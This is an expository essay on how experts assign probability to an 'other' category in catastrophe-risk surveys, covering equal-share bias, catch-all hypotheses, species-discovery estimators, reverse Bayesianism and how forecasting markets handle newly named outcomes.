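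The spread of the answers helps to separate these explanations. Nobody's belief can be below zero, so under the formula no answer can be below w/n. A respondent who gave a scenario 5% or less on a list of six must therefore have had a w of at most 0.3 (6 × 5%). Clarke and colleagues report that 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% to at least two. A respondent who wrote 5% had a w of 0.3 only if she thought the scenario impossible. If she believed it deserved 2%, her w was about 0.2.

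A pull that weak can't have made the averages nearly equal. If every respondent had a w of 0.3, removing the pull would change means of 15% and 18% to 14.3% and 18.6%, and raise the mean for "other" from 25% to 28.6%. The scenarios would still be close together. Disagreement between respondents therefore better explains most of the pattern, although the limit of 0.3 covers only 77% of respondents. Similar support for the scenarios also isn't very surprising, because Clarke and colleagues had picked the most prominent ones, and each was likely to have its advocates.

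A weakness of this argument is that the formula pulls every option towards an equal share with the same strength. People may instead dismiss some options and then divide 100% evenly among the rest, much as Fox's account of crossing out and counting suggests. A respondent who gave two scenarios 0% and the other four options 25% each would be among the 51% but have no view about the relative likelihood of the four.

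If every respondent had dismissed two options at random and divided their probability equally among the rest, every mean would be 16.7% and the average distance from the mean would be about 11 points, which is within the survey's range of 9 to 18. But every median would then be 25%, and the medians for the named scenarios were only 10% to 12.5%, so this can't be what most people did. Some may have done it. The published averages wouldn't show this, but in the individual answers the same figure would be repeated for every scenario a respondent hadn't dismissed.

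The Oxford survey of 2008 also suggests that people drop the equal starting point for events they consider practically impossible. Respondents judged each risk separately, so the natural partition was "happens" or "doesn't happen", with an equal share of 50%. The median for extinction by a natural pandemic was 0.05%. The formula, taken literally, would limit w to 0.001 for at least half of those who answered. It is more plausible that they never started at 50% than that they started there and adjusted almost perfectly.

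The number of options also affects totals for groups of scenarios. The median respondent in 2021 gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Clarke and colleagues took this as a sign that such concerns were still common but far from the only ones. However, an expert with no opinion who split the probability equally among the six options would have given the same total. If the survey had combined the three scenarios into one entry, leaving four options, a respondent with a w of 0.3 and a belief of 50% would have given that entry 42.5%.

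### Asking with two lists, or in stages

Since the pull depends on the number of options and the underlying belief doesn't, two lists of different lengths can reveal both. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the belief:

first answer − second answer = w × (1/n₁ − 1/n₂)

The expert who believes that "other" has a 40% probability answers 45% with two options and 28.3% with six. Her answers differ by 16.7 points and the equal shares differ by 33.3 points (50% minus 16.7%), so w, the weight on equal shares, is 16.7 / 33.3, or 0.5. Her belief is then (45% − 25%) / 0.5, or 40%. Averaging her two answers would give 36.7%, which is still pulled towards equal shares.

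An expert who sees both lists will remember what she wrote the first time. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, a later paper on correcting answers with a statistical model, treats the influence of one answer on the next as a separate bias. Designers can avoid it by giving each list to a random half of the experts, but they then learn only the average pull towards equal shares across experts.

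For the 2021 scenarios, a survey could show half the experts the original six options and the other half four, combining the three scenarios of AI systems out of control into one. If the mean for "other" was 25% in the first group and 27.5% in the second, w would be 2.5 divided by 8.3 (the difference in percentage points between an equal share of four options and of six), or 0.3. That would probably be an overestimate, because combining the scenarios also shortens their description, and support theory predicts that this alone would raise the share for "other".

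Another approach replaces the list with yes-or-no questions in stages. The survey first asks whether the cause would be on the list, and then divides the probability of "yes" among the named scenarios. This stops "other" from shrinking as the list grows, but the pull remains because the equal share for "other" is now 50%. An expert who believes "other" has a 5% probability, and whose w is 0.3, would answer 8.5% on a list of six options and 18.5% in the first stage of the staged survey.

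The order of the stages can matter even more. A respondent with no opinion might answer 50% to every yes-or-no question. If the question about "other" comes first, "other" gets 50%. If the five scenarios come first, one at a time, each on the assumption that the earlier ones weren't the cause, "other" gets the 3.1% left after five answers of 50%. Someone who knew nothing about AI could arrive at the 6.25% risk in Cappelen and colleagues' illustration by likewise answering 50% for each of the four survival stories.

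### Cancelling the equal share by subtraction

In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu (2008) propose a correction that uses differences between a person's own answers. They start from a model like the formula above, in which each judgement combines the support for an event with a term for equal shares. Subtracting one judgement from another removes this term if it is the same in both.

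Suppose every question is a yes-or-no question, so that n is always 2. For two mutually exclusive causes A and B,

judged P(A or B) − judged P(A) = [w/2 + (1 − w)(a + b)] − [w/2 + (1 − w)a] = (1 − w)b,

where a and b are the underlying beliefs. What remains is proportional to the belief in B. After repeating this for every cause on the list, the analyst divides each difference by their sum. The sum is 1 − w, because the beliefs add to 100%.

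Take an expert who believes that nuclear war deserves 40%, an engineered pandemic 30%, an AI system out of control 10% and "other" 20%, and whose w is 0.3. These are her answers when she is asked whether the catastrophe would have the cause or causes named:

| Question | Exact answer | Rounded to the nearest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war? | 43% | 45% |
| Pandemic? | 36% | 35% |
| Nuclear war or pandemic? | 64% | 65% |
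| Nuclear war or AI? | 50% | 50% |
| Nuclear war or "other"? | 57% | 55% |

Subtracting her 43% for nuclear war from the last three exact answers leaves 21 points for the pandemic, 7 for AI and 14 for "other", so she never has to judge "other" alone. Subtracting her 36% for the pandemic from the 64% leaves 28 points for nuclear war. Dividing each difference by their total, 70, gives exactly her beliefs, which are 40% for nuclear war, 30% for the pandemic, 10% for AI and 20% for "other".

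Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support their model, but they describe their evidence that the correction works as preliminary. Their title also limits the subject to continuous variables, such as price or temperature, where neighbouring ranges combine naturally into a larger one. A combined category such as "nuclear war or something not on this list" is much less natural to judge.

The correction also relies on the expert treating each question as a choice between two possibilities. If she still has all four causes in mind, the equal share is 25% for "nuclear war" and 50% for "nuclear war or other". She would answer 35.5% and 57%, a difference of 21.5 points. She would have given the same figure for "other" on an ordinary list of four, so the subtraction would not have removed any of the pull towards equal shares. The wording experiments show that people often think of more possibilities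 than the question suggests.

Subtraction also magnifies small errors. With the rounded answers in the table, the same calculation gives "other" 15.4%, 4.6 points below her belief. If the survey had shown her just the four options, she would have answered 21.5%, only 1.5 points too high. The correction is more useful when the belief is far from the equal share. On a list of eleven, an expert with the same w who believed the probability of "other" was 40% would answer 30.7%, an error of more than nine points.

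## How much probability to reserve for outcomes nobody listed

Removing the pull towards equal shares would show what an expert actually believes about "other", but not whether that belief is reasonable. Philosophers of science faced this question long before anyone surveyed experts on catastrophes, because scientists comparing rival theories also have to allow for theories nobody has thought of.

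### A hypothesis with no content

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true), then rescales the results to add to 100%. The statistician G. A. Barnard objected, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), that probabilities add to 100% only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that nobody can ever write a complete list.

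A catch-all completes the list only formally, because it predicts nothing in particular. Nineteenth-century physicists could work out what they should observe if light consisted of particles or if it consisted of waves, but not if both theories were false. Salmon points out in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that the catch-all covers every theory scientists have yet to discover, some of which would make the evidence certain. To work out how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, one would have to guess the future history of science.

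The missing likelihood can greatly change the probability of an unlisted explanation. In an example from *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), a food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected with salmonella in a kitchen that takes the required precautions, and 20% in one that doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion in a careful kitchen and 0.032% in a careless one. Suppose she had given "some other explanation" a prior of 1% and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. If the other explanation makes five positives certain, as contaminated test strips would, its probability rises to 98%. If it gives them a chance of 1 in 10,000, its probability falls to 0.6%. She can't choose between these figures without specifying what the other explanation is.

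Experts have difficulty using the past to estimate the probability of "other" because it includes, in unknown proportions, dangers that already exist and dangers that don't exist yet. Eight decades without a nuclear war are some evidence against a high yearly risk of one. They are also evidence against a high risk from unlisted dangers that existed throughout that time, but not against a high risk from dangers that some technology of the 2050s will create.

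Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only the named hypotheses. For two hypotheses A and B and evidence E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)],

and the catch-all doesn't appear. A survey designer who followed him would publish ratios. If an expert gives nuclear war 40% and an engineered pandemic 30%, she considers nuclear war four thirds as likely, and this ratio stays the same if she later doubles her reserve and shrinks the named scenarios in proportion. But the ratio is no help to a government that wants to know how much to spend on dangers that aren't on the list.

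### An open mind without a number

Without a catch-all, experts who divide 100% among the named scenarios give everything else a probability of zero. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, therefore reserves probabilities of 0% and 100% for statements that are logically false or true. It isn't logically certain that the cause will be on the list, so the catch-all must get more than 0%, but the rule doesn't determine how much more.

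The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed the catch-all in 1970 as part of an account of scientific reasoning. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, it stood for everything outside the hypotheses "seriously proposed" so far. Shimony thought that including it showed an open mind, but Wenmackers and Romeijn report that he advised against giving it a number.

Shimony says in *Vindication* that every seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of being accepted. He admits that any precise definition of "seriously proposed" would be arbitrary, and prefers a broad reading based on the circumstances of the proposal rather than its author's credentials. For a survey, this suggests that if a respondent writes in a well-argued scenario, it should get its own entry in the next round.

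Shimony also gives a reason not to let the reserve take nearly all the probability from the listed scenarios. If people treated hypotheses nobody has suggested as favourably as those researchers have worked out, they would deny that humans are any good at guessing and give up the chance of systematic knowledge. Paul Teller objected that no argument about method can settle whether serious proposals tend to be closer to the truth, because that is a question of fact. Shimony partly conceded the point and appealed to the long experience of science. That experience is much less help with catastrophes, because researchers have no comparable record of catastrophic scenarios that came true.

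Wenmackers and Romeijn turn Shimony's advice into a procedure. They write the reserve as τ, an unknown between 0 and 1, and multiply the probability of each listed scenario by (1 − τ). Suppose an expert would give nuclear war 50%, an engineered pandemic 37.5% and an out-of-control AI system 12.5% if she knew that the cause was on the list. Her probability for nuclear war is then 50% × (1 − τ). She can also leave τ out and state all her probabilities assuming that the list contains the true cause.

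Someone who gives probabilities only on the assumption that the list contains the cause can be criticized for never saying what she actually believes. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this to leave room for new theories. A designer who takes their advice would print "assuming that the cause is on this list" above the results, which is honest but leaves each reader to decide how likely the assumption is.

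### Arguing from past failures of imagination

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a reason to think the unknown part is large. In a 2006 book he examined cases in which scientists eliminated all the rivals they could think of and concluded that the remaining theory was true. Later scientists preferred theories that the first group had never considered. He inferred that our best theories about fundamental matters probably also have equally plausible rivals that nobody has conceived. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes this as combining the older arguments that the same data can fit several theories and that successful theories have often turned out to be false.

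*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* restates Stanford's argument in probabilities. If at least one unconceived theory is probably as plausible as the best available theory, then the catch-all should get about as much probability as that theory, or more. Even after scientists eliminate every other named rival, the best theory's probability is at most

P(best) / [P(best) + P(catch-all)],

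which is about one half.

In a survey, this would mean giving "other" at least as much probability as the leading scenario. An expert who puts the probabilities of catastrophe from nuclear war, a pandemic and an AI system in the ratio 4:3:1 would add 4 for "other", reserving 4/12, or 33%. Respondents to the 2021 survey of AI scenarios went further as a group, with a median for "other" well above that for any named scenario.

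The history of catastrophe lists gives Stanford's argument some support. Someone listing possible causes of a global catastrophe in 1900 would have had no reason to include nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system. However, none of these has killed a billion people. They show that people keep discovering new ways for a catastrophe to happen, but not that the next catastrophe is likely to have an undiscovered cause.

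*Limits of Conceivability in the Study of the Future* describes a standard reply to arguments of this kind, which is that well-supported rivals are so rare in practice that worrying about them is like worrying about an evil demon. Stanford's historical cases answer that reply, but not the objections in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. One is that his cases show only that people overlook plausible alternatives when there are any, not that there are any now. Another is that if scientists can't tell when they have run out of alternatives, they also can't tell which fields still have undiscovered ones.

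The paper also argues that evidence of completeness may come with time, if a theory survives generations of determined attempts to find a rival. Time offers less hope for catastrophe lists, because a new technology can make a complete list incomplete. The paper tentatively concludes that, until such evidence arrives, people may reasonably be more optimistic or more pessimistic about what is missing. On this view, an expert who reserves 5% and one who reserves 40% can both be reasonable, so a designer shouldn't discard either answer as a mistake and would learn more by asking each expert for a reason.

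### Counting how often new kinds turn up

Statisticians have rules for calculating how much probability to reserve for outcomes nobody has listed. They developed some of them for biologists who catch animals one after another and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't seen. Nobody can give a probability to a particular unknown species, but it makes sense to give one to the event that the next animal belongs to some new species, because that event can be described without naming the species.

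Suppose a biologist has caught 20 animals of 8 species, and she caught four of those species only once. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next animal will be a new species as the share of animals whose species she has caught exactly once, which is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The reasoning is that any of the 20 animals could have been the last one caught. The last animal would have been a new species only if she had caught no others of its species, and this is true of 4 of the 20.

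The other rules need a prior opinion about novelty. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, discusses a formula associated with Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell. After T cases of k different kinds,

P(next case is of a new kind) = (a × k + t) / (T + t),

and a kind that has already appeared n times has a probability of (n − a) / (T + t). The number a is at least 0 and less than 1, and t is greater than −a.

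Schipper explains the two numbers, t and a, with an imaginary urn that at first contains only a black ball of weight t. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. Drawing black means that something new has turned up, and the person then returns the ball and adds two more, one of a new colour with weight 1 − a and a black one with weight a. If she draws a colour instead, she returns the ball and adds another of the same colour with weight 1. A larger t therefore means that she expected more novelty from the start, and a larger a means that each surprise does more to make her expect further surprises.

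| Rule | a | t | Chance that case 21 is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (1838) | 0 | 1 | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| Ewens (1972), with t = 5 | 0 | 5 | 5/25 = 20% |
| Pitman–Zabell | 0.5 | 1 | 5/21 = 23.8% |
| Good–Turing | – | – | 4/20 = 20% |

De Morgan's rule and Ewens's rule are special cases of the Pitman–Zabell formula. Both set a to 0, and De Morgan's also sets t to 1.

The fivefold gap between 4.8% and 23.8% comes entirely from a. With a at 0, which is De Morgan's rule, the biologist ignores how many species she has found, so she would answer 4.8% even if all 20 animals had been the same species. Her probability for animal 22 then falls to 4.5% whether or not animal 21 is a new species. With a at 0.5, she treats the eight species found so far as evidence that there are more to come, so her probability for animal 22 rises to 25% if animal 21 is new and falls to 22.7% if it isn't.

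She can use the record to narrow the choice. Before the first catch, De Morgan's rule predicts an average of 3.6 species among 20 animals, well below the actual 8. The setting with a = 0.5 and t = 1 fits better, predicting 8.3. Ewens's rule with t = 5 fits about as well, predicting 8.5, so she can't tell from 20 animals which of these two is right. Their predictions differ more as the record grows. If she had found 30 species after 200 animals, the chance that the next animal would be a new species would be 2.4% under Ewens's rule and 8% under the setting with a = 0.5.

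### Do catastrophes fit these rules?

All four rules assume that the order of the cases carries no information. With three cases, for example, seeing two of the same kind and then one of a new kind must be as probable as seeing one kind and then two of another. Schipper suggests this may be reasonable when each case arises in a similar way, as when a funding agency chooses projects by the same procedure every year.

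The way catastrophes arise changes from one century to the next. Suppose a historian has a record of 20 disasters of eight kinds, and four of those kinds first appeared among the last five disasters. She would suspect that something had changed, perhaps because of a new technology, and expect more new kinds. The formulas would give a new kind the same probability as if all eight had appeared at the start of the record.

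There are also too few cases. No catastrophe has killed a billion people, so T and k are both zero, and the Pitman–Zabell formula gives t/t, or 100%, for any positive t. This is correct but useless, because the first case of anything is always of a new kind. The formula also gives the probability that the next case is of a kind that hasn't happened before, which can include kinds on the list. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be the first of its kind, but it wouldn't count as "other", because it is on the list.

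An analyst could use smaller disasters instead, but then the result depends on how she sorts them. If the four kinds that appeared once were all types of industrial accident and she merged them into one, no kind would have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate would fall from 20% to zero, even though the same disasters had occurred. Survivorship also biases the record, which can't include any disaster that caused human extinction.

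The rules are better suited to experts' suggestions than to catastrophes. If experts write in missing scenarios privately, the order of their answers should carry little information. If they make 50 suggestions, and 15 are scenarios that only one expert mentioned, the chance that the next suggestion will be new is about 30%, so the designer should probably keep asking before she closes the list. She can't use this estimate as the probability of "other", because it concerns what the field can think of.

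### Unforeseen events that resemble foreseen ones

Someone preparing for a catastrophe may care more about its effects than its cause. Bordley (1993) starts from this point in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*. Bordley notes that analysts usually ignore unforeseen events when they compare decisions, which is harmless only if every decision would turn out equally well or badly in such an event. In practice, an unforeseen event may closely resemble a foreseen one.

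His method ranks the characteristics of events by how much they matter to the decision. It then matches each unforeseen event to the foreseen events that share its most important characteristics. If several match equally well, the method divides its probability equally among them. It leaves out unforeseen events that resemble nothing on the list.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to store food, and an expert gives nuclear war 40%, an engineered pandemic 30%, an out-of-control AI system 10% and "other" 20%. She thinks that 6 of the 20 points for "other" belong to events that would ruin harvests, as a nuclear war would, 8 to events that would cut off supplies, as either a nuclear war or a pandemic would, and 6 to events unlike anything on the list. Adding the first 6 points to nuclear war and splitting the 8 evenly between nuclear war and the pandemic gives nuclear war 50 points and the pandemic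 34, while the AI system keeps its 10. The last 6 points are left out, so dividing by the remaining 94 gives 53% for nuclear war, 36% for the pandemic and 11% for the AI system.

These figures are weights for choosing a policy. The expert doesn't believe nuclear war would be the cause in 53% of cases, so a newspaper that printed the number without explanation would mislead its readers. Bordley suggests people may make such adjustments in their heads, which might account for some judgements that seem irrational. If survey respondents do so, part of the probability missing from "other" may have gone to named scenarios because those scenarios resemble the unknown ones.

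A designer can use the idea without the formula by asking what share of "other" would call for the same preparations as each listed scenario. Bordley also mentions that an analyst could list combinations of characteristics instead of events. Such a list can be complete, because every catastrophe, whatever its cause, either ruins harvests or doesn't, and either cuts off supplies or doesn't. The expert would still have to judge how likely each combination is, including the share of that probability that comes from causes she can't imagine.

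### A range in place of one number

Bordley argues that unforeseen events also weaken the betting argument for single, exact probabilities. A sensible person may refuse to bet either for or against an event because she worries about how the bet would affect her if something unforeseen happened. Some theories of probability allow for this by giving an event a lower and an upper probability. Roughly, the lower one is the highest price at which she would buy a betting ticket on the event, and the upper one is the lowest price at which she would sell it. At prices between the two, she would neither buy nor sell.

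In Bordley's model, the range comes from not knowing which foreseen event an unforeseen one should count towards. In the city example, nuclear war gets 46 of the 94 points (49%) if none of the 8 shared points go to it, and 54 (57%) if all of them do.

For the reserve itself, an expert might say that "other" deserves between 10% and 40%. If she still considers the named scenarios to be in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1, all her other probabilities become ranges too:

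| Outcome | If "other" gets 10% | If "other" gets 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 45% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemic | 33.8% | 22.5% |
| AI system out of control | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Other | 10% | 40% |

The expert considers nuclear war more likely than the pandemic at every value of the reserve. But the two ranges overlap between 30% and 33.8%, so a reader who saw only the ranges might think she can't say which is more likely. A designer who collects ranges should therefore also ask for the ratios between the named scenarios, and publish both.

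Giving the reserve as a range also has drawbacks. An expert who takes Wenmackers and Romeijn literally and lets the reserve be anything from 0 to 100% can say only that the probability of nuclear war is between 0 and 50%. If she narrows the range, she has to justify two numbers for the reserve instead of one. Ranges also don't remove the tendency towards equal shares.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

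Experts also need to allow for errors in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

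A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that medical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

A safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States concluded that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth with an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Part of its evidence was that similar collisions occur constantly in space and stars have survived them. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark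 and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. Observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year. The flaw in the argument apparently didn't mean that the collider was dangerous, so the formula needs a separate probability of catastrophe when the argument fails.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the larger collider near Geneva. No human reasoning is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. Ord and colleagues think more highly of the structure of a safety analysis that Mangano co-wrote, which uses three arguments in sequence, so that each still supports the case for safety if the earlier ones fail.

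Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters for "other" when an expert thinks the list is nearly complete. Suppose her argument gives "other" only 1%, but she sees a 20% chance that the argument is wrong. If it is wrong, she would give "other" 30%. Her reserve should then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. If her argument had given 20%, the same doubt would have raised it only to 22%. If she has instead miscalculated the risk of a natural pandemic, the extra probability belongs to natural pandemics, not to "other".

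A designer who follows Ord and colleagues would ask experts who give very low probabilities how likely their reasoning is to be wrong, and what probability they would give if it were. She should first check whether an expert's figure already includes this doubt, since intuitive estimates often do and the formula would then count it twice. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess a risk while another tries to show that the assessment is too reassuring. For a scenario list, one group could write the list and a separate group could look for missing scenarios.

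In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the part due to unforeseen dangers of human origin at about 1 in 30, or a fifth of the total. The 2021 respondents' median for "other" was also 20%, but this agreement is weak support for either figure, because both are personal judgements and the survey covered only catastrophes due to AI. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Changing only the estimate for unforeseen dangers by that much would put its share of the total anywhere from 8% to 43%.

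He also gave 1 in 50 to "other" human-caused risks, separately from the unforeseen ones. A single catch-all category would combine the two and hold about 32% of the total. Survey designers could likewise ask separately about dangers the expert can name that are missing from the list, and dangers nobody has thought of. They could then investigate the named ones and add them to the next list. Splitting the question may itself raise the combined share, so that share isn't directly comparable with the single figure from an earlier survey.

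## What happens when an unlisted outcome gets a name

When a new scenario joins the list, its probability has to come from the entries already there. Suppose an expert has assumed that a catastrophe happens and given scenario A 30%, scenario B 30% and "other" 40%. After the survey closes, a colleague describes scenario D, which wasn't on the list, and she puts it at 10%. Her answers now add to 110%. She can get back to 100% with a carve-out, which takes all ten points from "other", or with a proportional cut, which multiplies every old answer by 0.9:

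| Outcome | Before | Carve-out | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| D | – | 10% | 10% |
| Other | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| *Neither A nor B* | *40%* | *40%* | *46%* |

The carve-out follows the definition of the catch-all, which included D in the 40% even if she had never thought of it. The proportional cut is right if she set her 40% by thinking of a few dangers, such as an asteroid and a climate collapse, and D wasn't one of them. Her old answers then hold only on the assumption that D isn't the cause, and under that assumption A's probability is still 27% / 90%, or 30%.

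Some people use "Other" to mean a single outcome. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, the market *What month will limit orders allow you to sell shares properly* was about the month in which the site would improve a trading feature. In the comments, a user who had just added December 2025 as an option hoped nobody minded. Another replied that he had been treating "Other" as December 2025, so for him the new option covered everything "Other" had meant.

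If D overlaps with a listed scenario, some of its probability should come from that scenario. If six of D's ten percentage points cover futures the expert had already counted under A, and the other four come from "other", the result is 24% for A, 30% for B, 10% for D and 36% for "other".

The carve-out is also limited by the size of "other". If she had judged D at 50%, "other" would have fallen to −10%, so at least ten points would have had to come from A and B. Repeated discoveries can also use up "other", since four new scenarios at 10% each would leave it with nothing. If each new scenario instead enters at 10% and reduces all existing probabilities proportionally, "other" still has 26% after the fourth, but A and B have fallen to about 20% each.

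### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, developed a theory of how beliefs change when someone discovers a possibility. Its central rule is that the ratio between outcomes she already knew stays fixed. For any two such outcomes E and F,

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F).

Ordinary Bayesian updating rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This rule does the reverse. It adds a possibility and scales down the probabilities of the rest, so that ruling out the new possibility would restore the old probabilities.

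To see why the rule is attractive, suppose the expert values a ticket on A and a ticket on B equally. The discovery of D adds futures in which both tickets are worthless, which gives her no reason to prefer one. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choices like this, including that a person's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which courses of action she is considering. In *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), they show that the rule doesn't require people to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the results.

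The choice between the carve-out and the proportional cut depends on which old outcomes count as known. Keeping ratios fixed doesn't settle it alone, because A and B are equally likely under both methods. If "neither A nor B" counts as known, its ratio to A must stay at 40 to 30. The carve-out preserves this, and the cut changes it to 46 to 27. If the 40% belonged to asteroids and climate collapse, the ratio of those dangers to A must stay at 40 to 30, as it does under the cut. The carve-out would make asteroids less likely merely because somebody had thought of D.

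In the 2013 theory, people don't suspect that anything is missing, so they set aside no probability for "other". Someone who gave A and B 50% each would move to, for example, 45% each and 10% for the new outcome. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to people who expect to learn of things they can't now imagine. Such a person has a belief about how likely she is to discover an unknown consequence, and she gives that consequence a value although she can't describe it and it may not exist. For a planner, this amounts to estimating both how likely "other" is and how bad it would be.

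Schipper shows that the De Morgan, Ewens and Pitman–Zabell rules for predicting new species all keep the ratios between the probabilities of known species fixed, while a rule that Kuipers proposed in 1973 doesn't. But the first three rules differ in how a discovery changes the chance of further surprises, which corresponds to the size of the reserve. Under De Morgan's and Ewens's rules, discovering a species shrinks that chance by the same factor as the probabilities of the species already known, which is the proportional cut. Under the Pitman–Zabell setting used earlier for the biologist with 20 animals, a discovery raises it. Schipper also mentions an argument by Grant and Quiggin (2013) that people who have become aware of new events in the past should infer that there are more to come.

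On that reasoning, the expert could leave "other" at 40% and take D's ten percentage points equally from A and B, which would fall to 25% each and keep their one-to-one ratio. However, the biologist has caught an animal, whereas nobody has seen D happen. A new description shows that the list had a gap, which is weaker evidence about how catastrophes start than an observed case would be.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism, the reserve, τ, has no numerical value, so the expert doesn't have to say how large it is. When D is named, its probability comes out of τ, and she only has to compare D with the scenarios already named. If A and B are equally likely and she finds D a third as likely as A, the ratio of A to B to D is 3 : 3 : 1. Their shares of the probability given to named scenarios are then 43%, 43% and 14%.

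The published share for A has dropped from 50% to 43%, although the expert hasn't changed her mind about A. Both figures are calculated on the assumption, printed above the results, that the list contains the cause, but the list is now longer. A newspaper comparing the two figures could easily report that experts had become less worried about A.

### When the discovery bears on the old outcomes

Mahtani (2021) and Steele and Stefánsson (2021) criticised reverse Bayesianism with cases in which the discovery itself is a reason to revise the old ratios. In an adapted version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, the food inspector starts with equal odds on a careful and a careless kitchen, and five positive tests make the careless one about 3 million times as likely. If she only then thinks of contaminated test strips, and gives them the same 1% prior in either kind of kitchen, the probability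 of contamination again rises to 98%. But results from contaminated strips are not evidence about the kitchen, so the probabilities of a careful and a careless kitchen return to about 50% each.

A defender of the rule can reply that the inspector's old judgement compared only careful and careless kitchens *with clean strips*, and that this ratio is still 3 million to 1. On that reading the rule holds, but it no longer helps her answer the question she cares about, which is whether the kitchen is careful.

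The same can happen in a catastrophe survey. Let A be nuclear war, B an engineered pandemic and D an engineered crop disease that causes famine. If the description of D shows that small laboratories can alter viruses more easily than the expert had assumed, she should also raise her probability for B. She might end at 27% for A, 33% for B, 10% for D and 30% for "other". An analyst who applied the carve-out or the proportional cut without asking her would get B wrong.

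*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends the rule to discoveries that also rule out old possibilities. The person removes the excluded possibilities and keeps the ratios among the rest. Suppose 20 of B's 30 points were for laboratory accidents and 10 for deliberate attacks, and the research behind D shows that the accidents can't happen. That leaves 30 points for A, 10 for B and 40 for "other". Scaling these 80 points to 90, to make room for D at 10%, gives 33.75% for A, 11.25% for B and 45% for "other". The method doesn't cover a discovery that only makes accidents less plausible, because such a discovery excludes nothing.

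Economists still use reverse Bayesianism in their models. An appendix to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) uses it to relate the beliefs a principal, the party who designs a contract, holds when she is aware of more possible types to those she holds when aware of fewer. Experiments such as the one by Becker and colleagues (2022), which Schipper cites, can test whether people keep the ratios fixed. Survey designers could also test this by describing D to experts who have already answered and asking them for all the probabilities again. If the ratio of A to B changes, the experts' reasons would help show whether they had learned something or answered inconsistently.

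### New options on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms face this problem whenever a new candidate enters an election that people have started forecasting. They also have to decide what happens to money or points already staked on "other".

According to Manifold, the creator of a multiple-choice market on its site can make the answers independent or have their probabilities add to 100%. If they add to 100%, the market needs an "Other" answer before anyone can add new ones. In a May 2024 version of *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, the program that adds answers, someone with 100 shares in "Other" kept them and received 100 shares in the new answer for free. Someone with 100 shares against "Other" had them replaced by 100 shares in each of the older named answers. Both bets still paid out in the same futures as before.

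Polymarket uses a different system for events in which new outcomes may emerge. According to its *Negative Risk Markets* page, such an event opens with named outcomes, an explicit "Other" and some placeholders, such as "Person A". When a new candidate appears, Polymarket assigns them a placeholder, and "Other" then covers less. The page describes no compensation for people who hold "Other". Polymarket tells users to trade only on named outcomes and to avoid "Other" because its definition changes.

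With the probabilities from the carve-out, and if nobody saw D coming, 100 shares that each pay 1 would change in value like this:

| Holding | Before D has a name | After, on Manifold | After, on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shares in "other" | 40 | 40 (30 in "other", 10 in D) | 30 |
| 100 shares against "other" | 60 | 60 (30 in A, 30 in B) | 70 |

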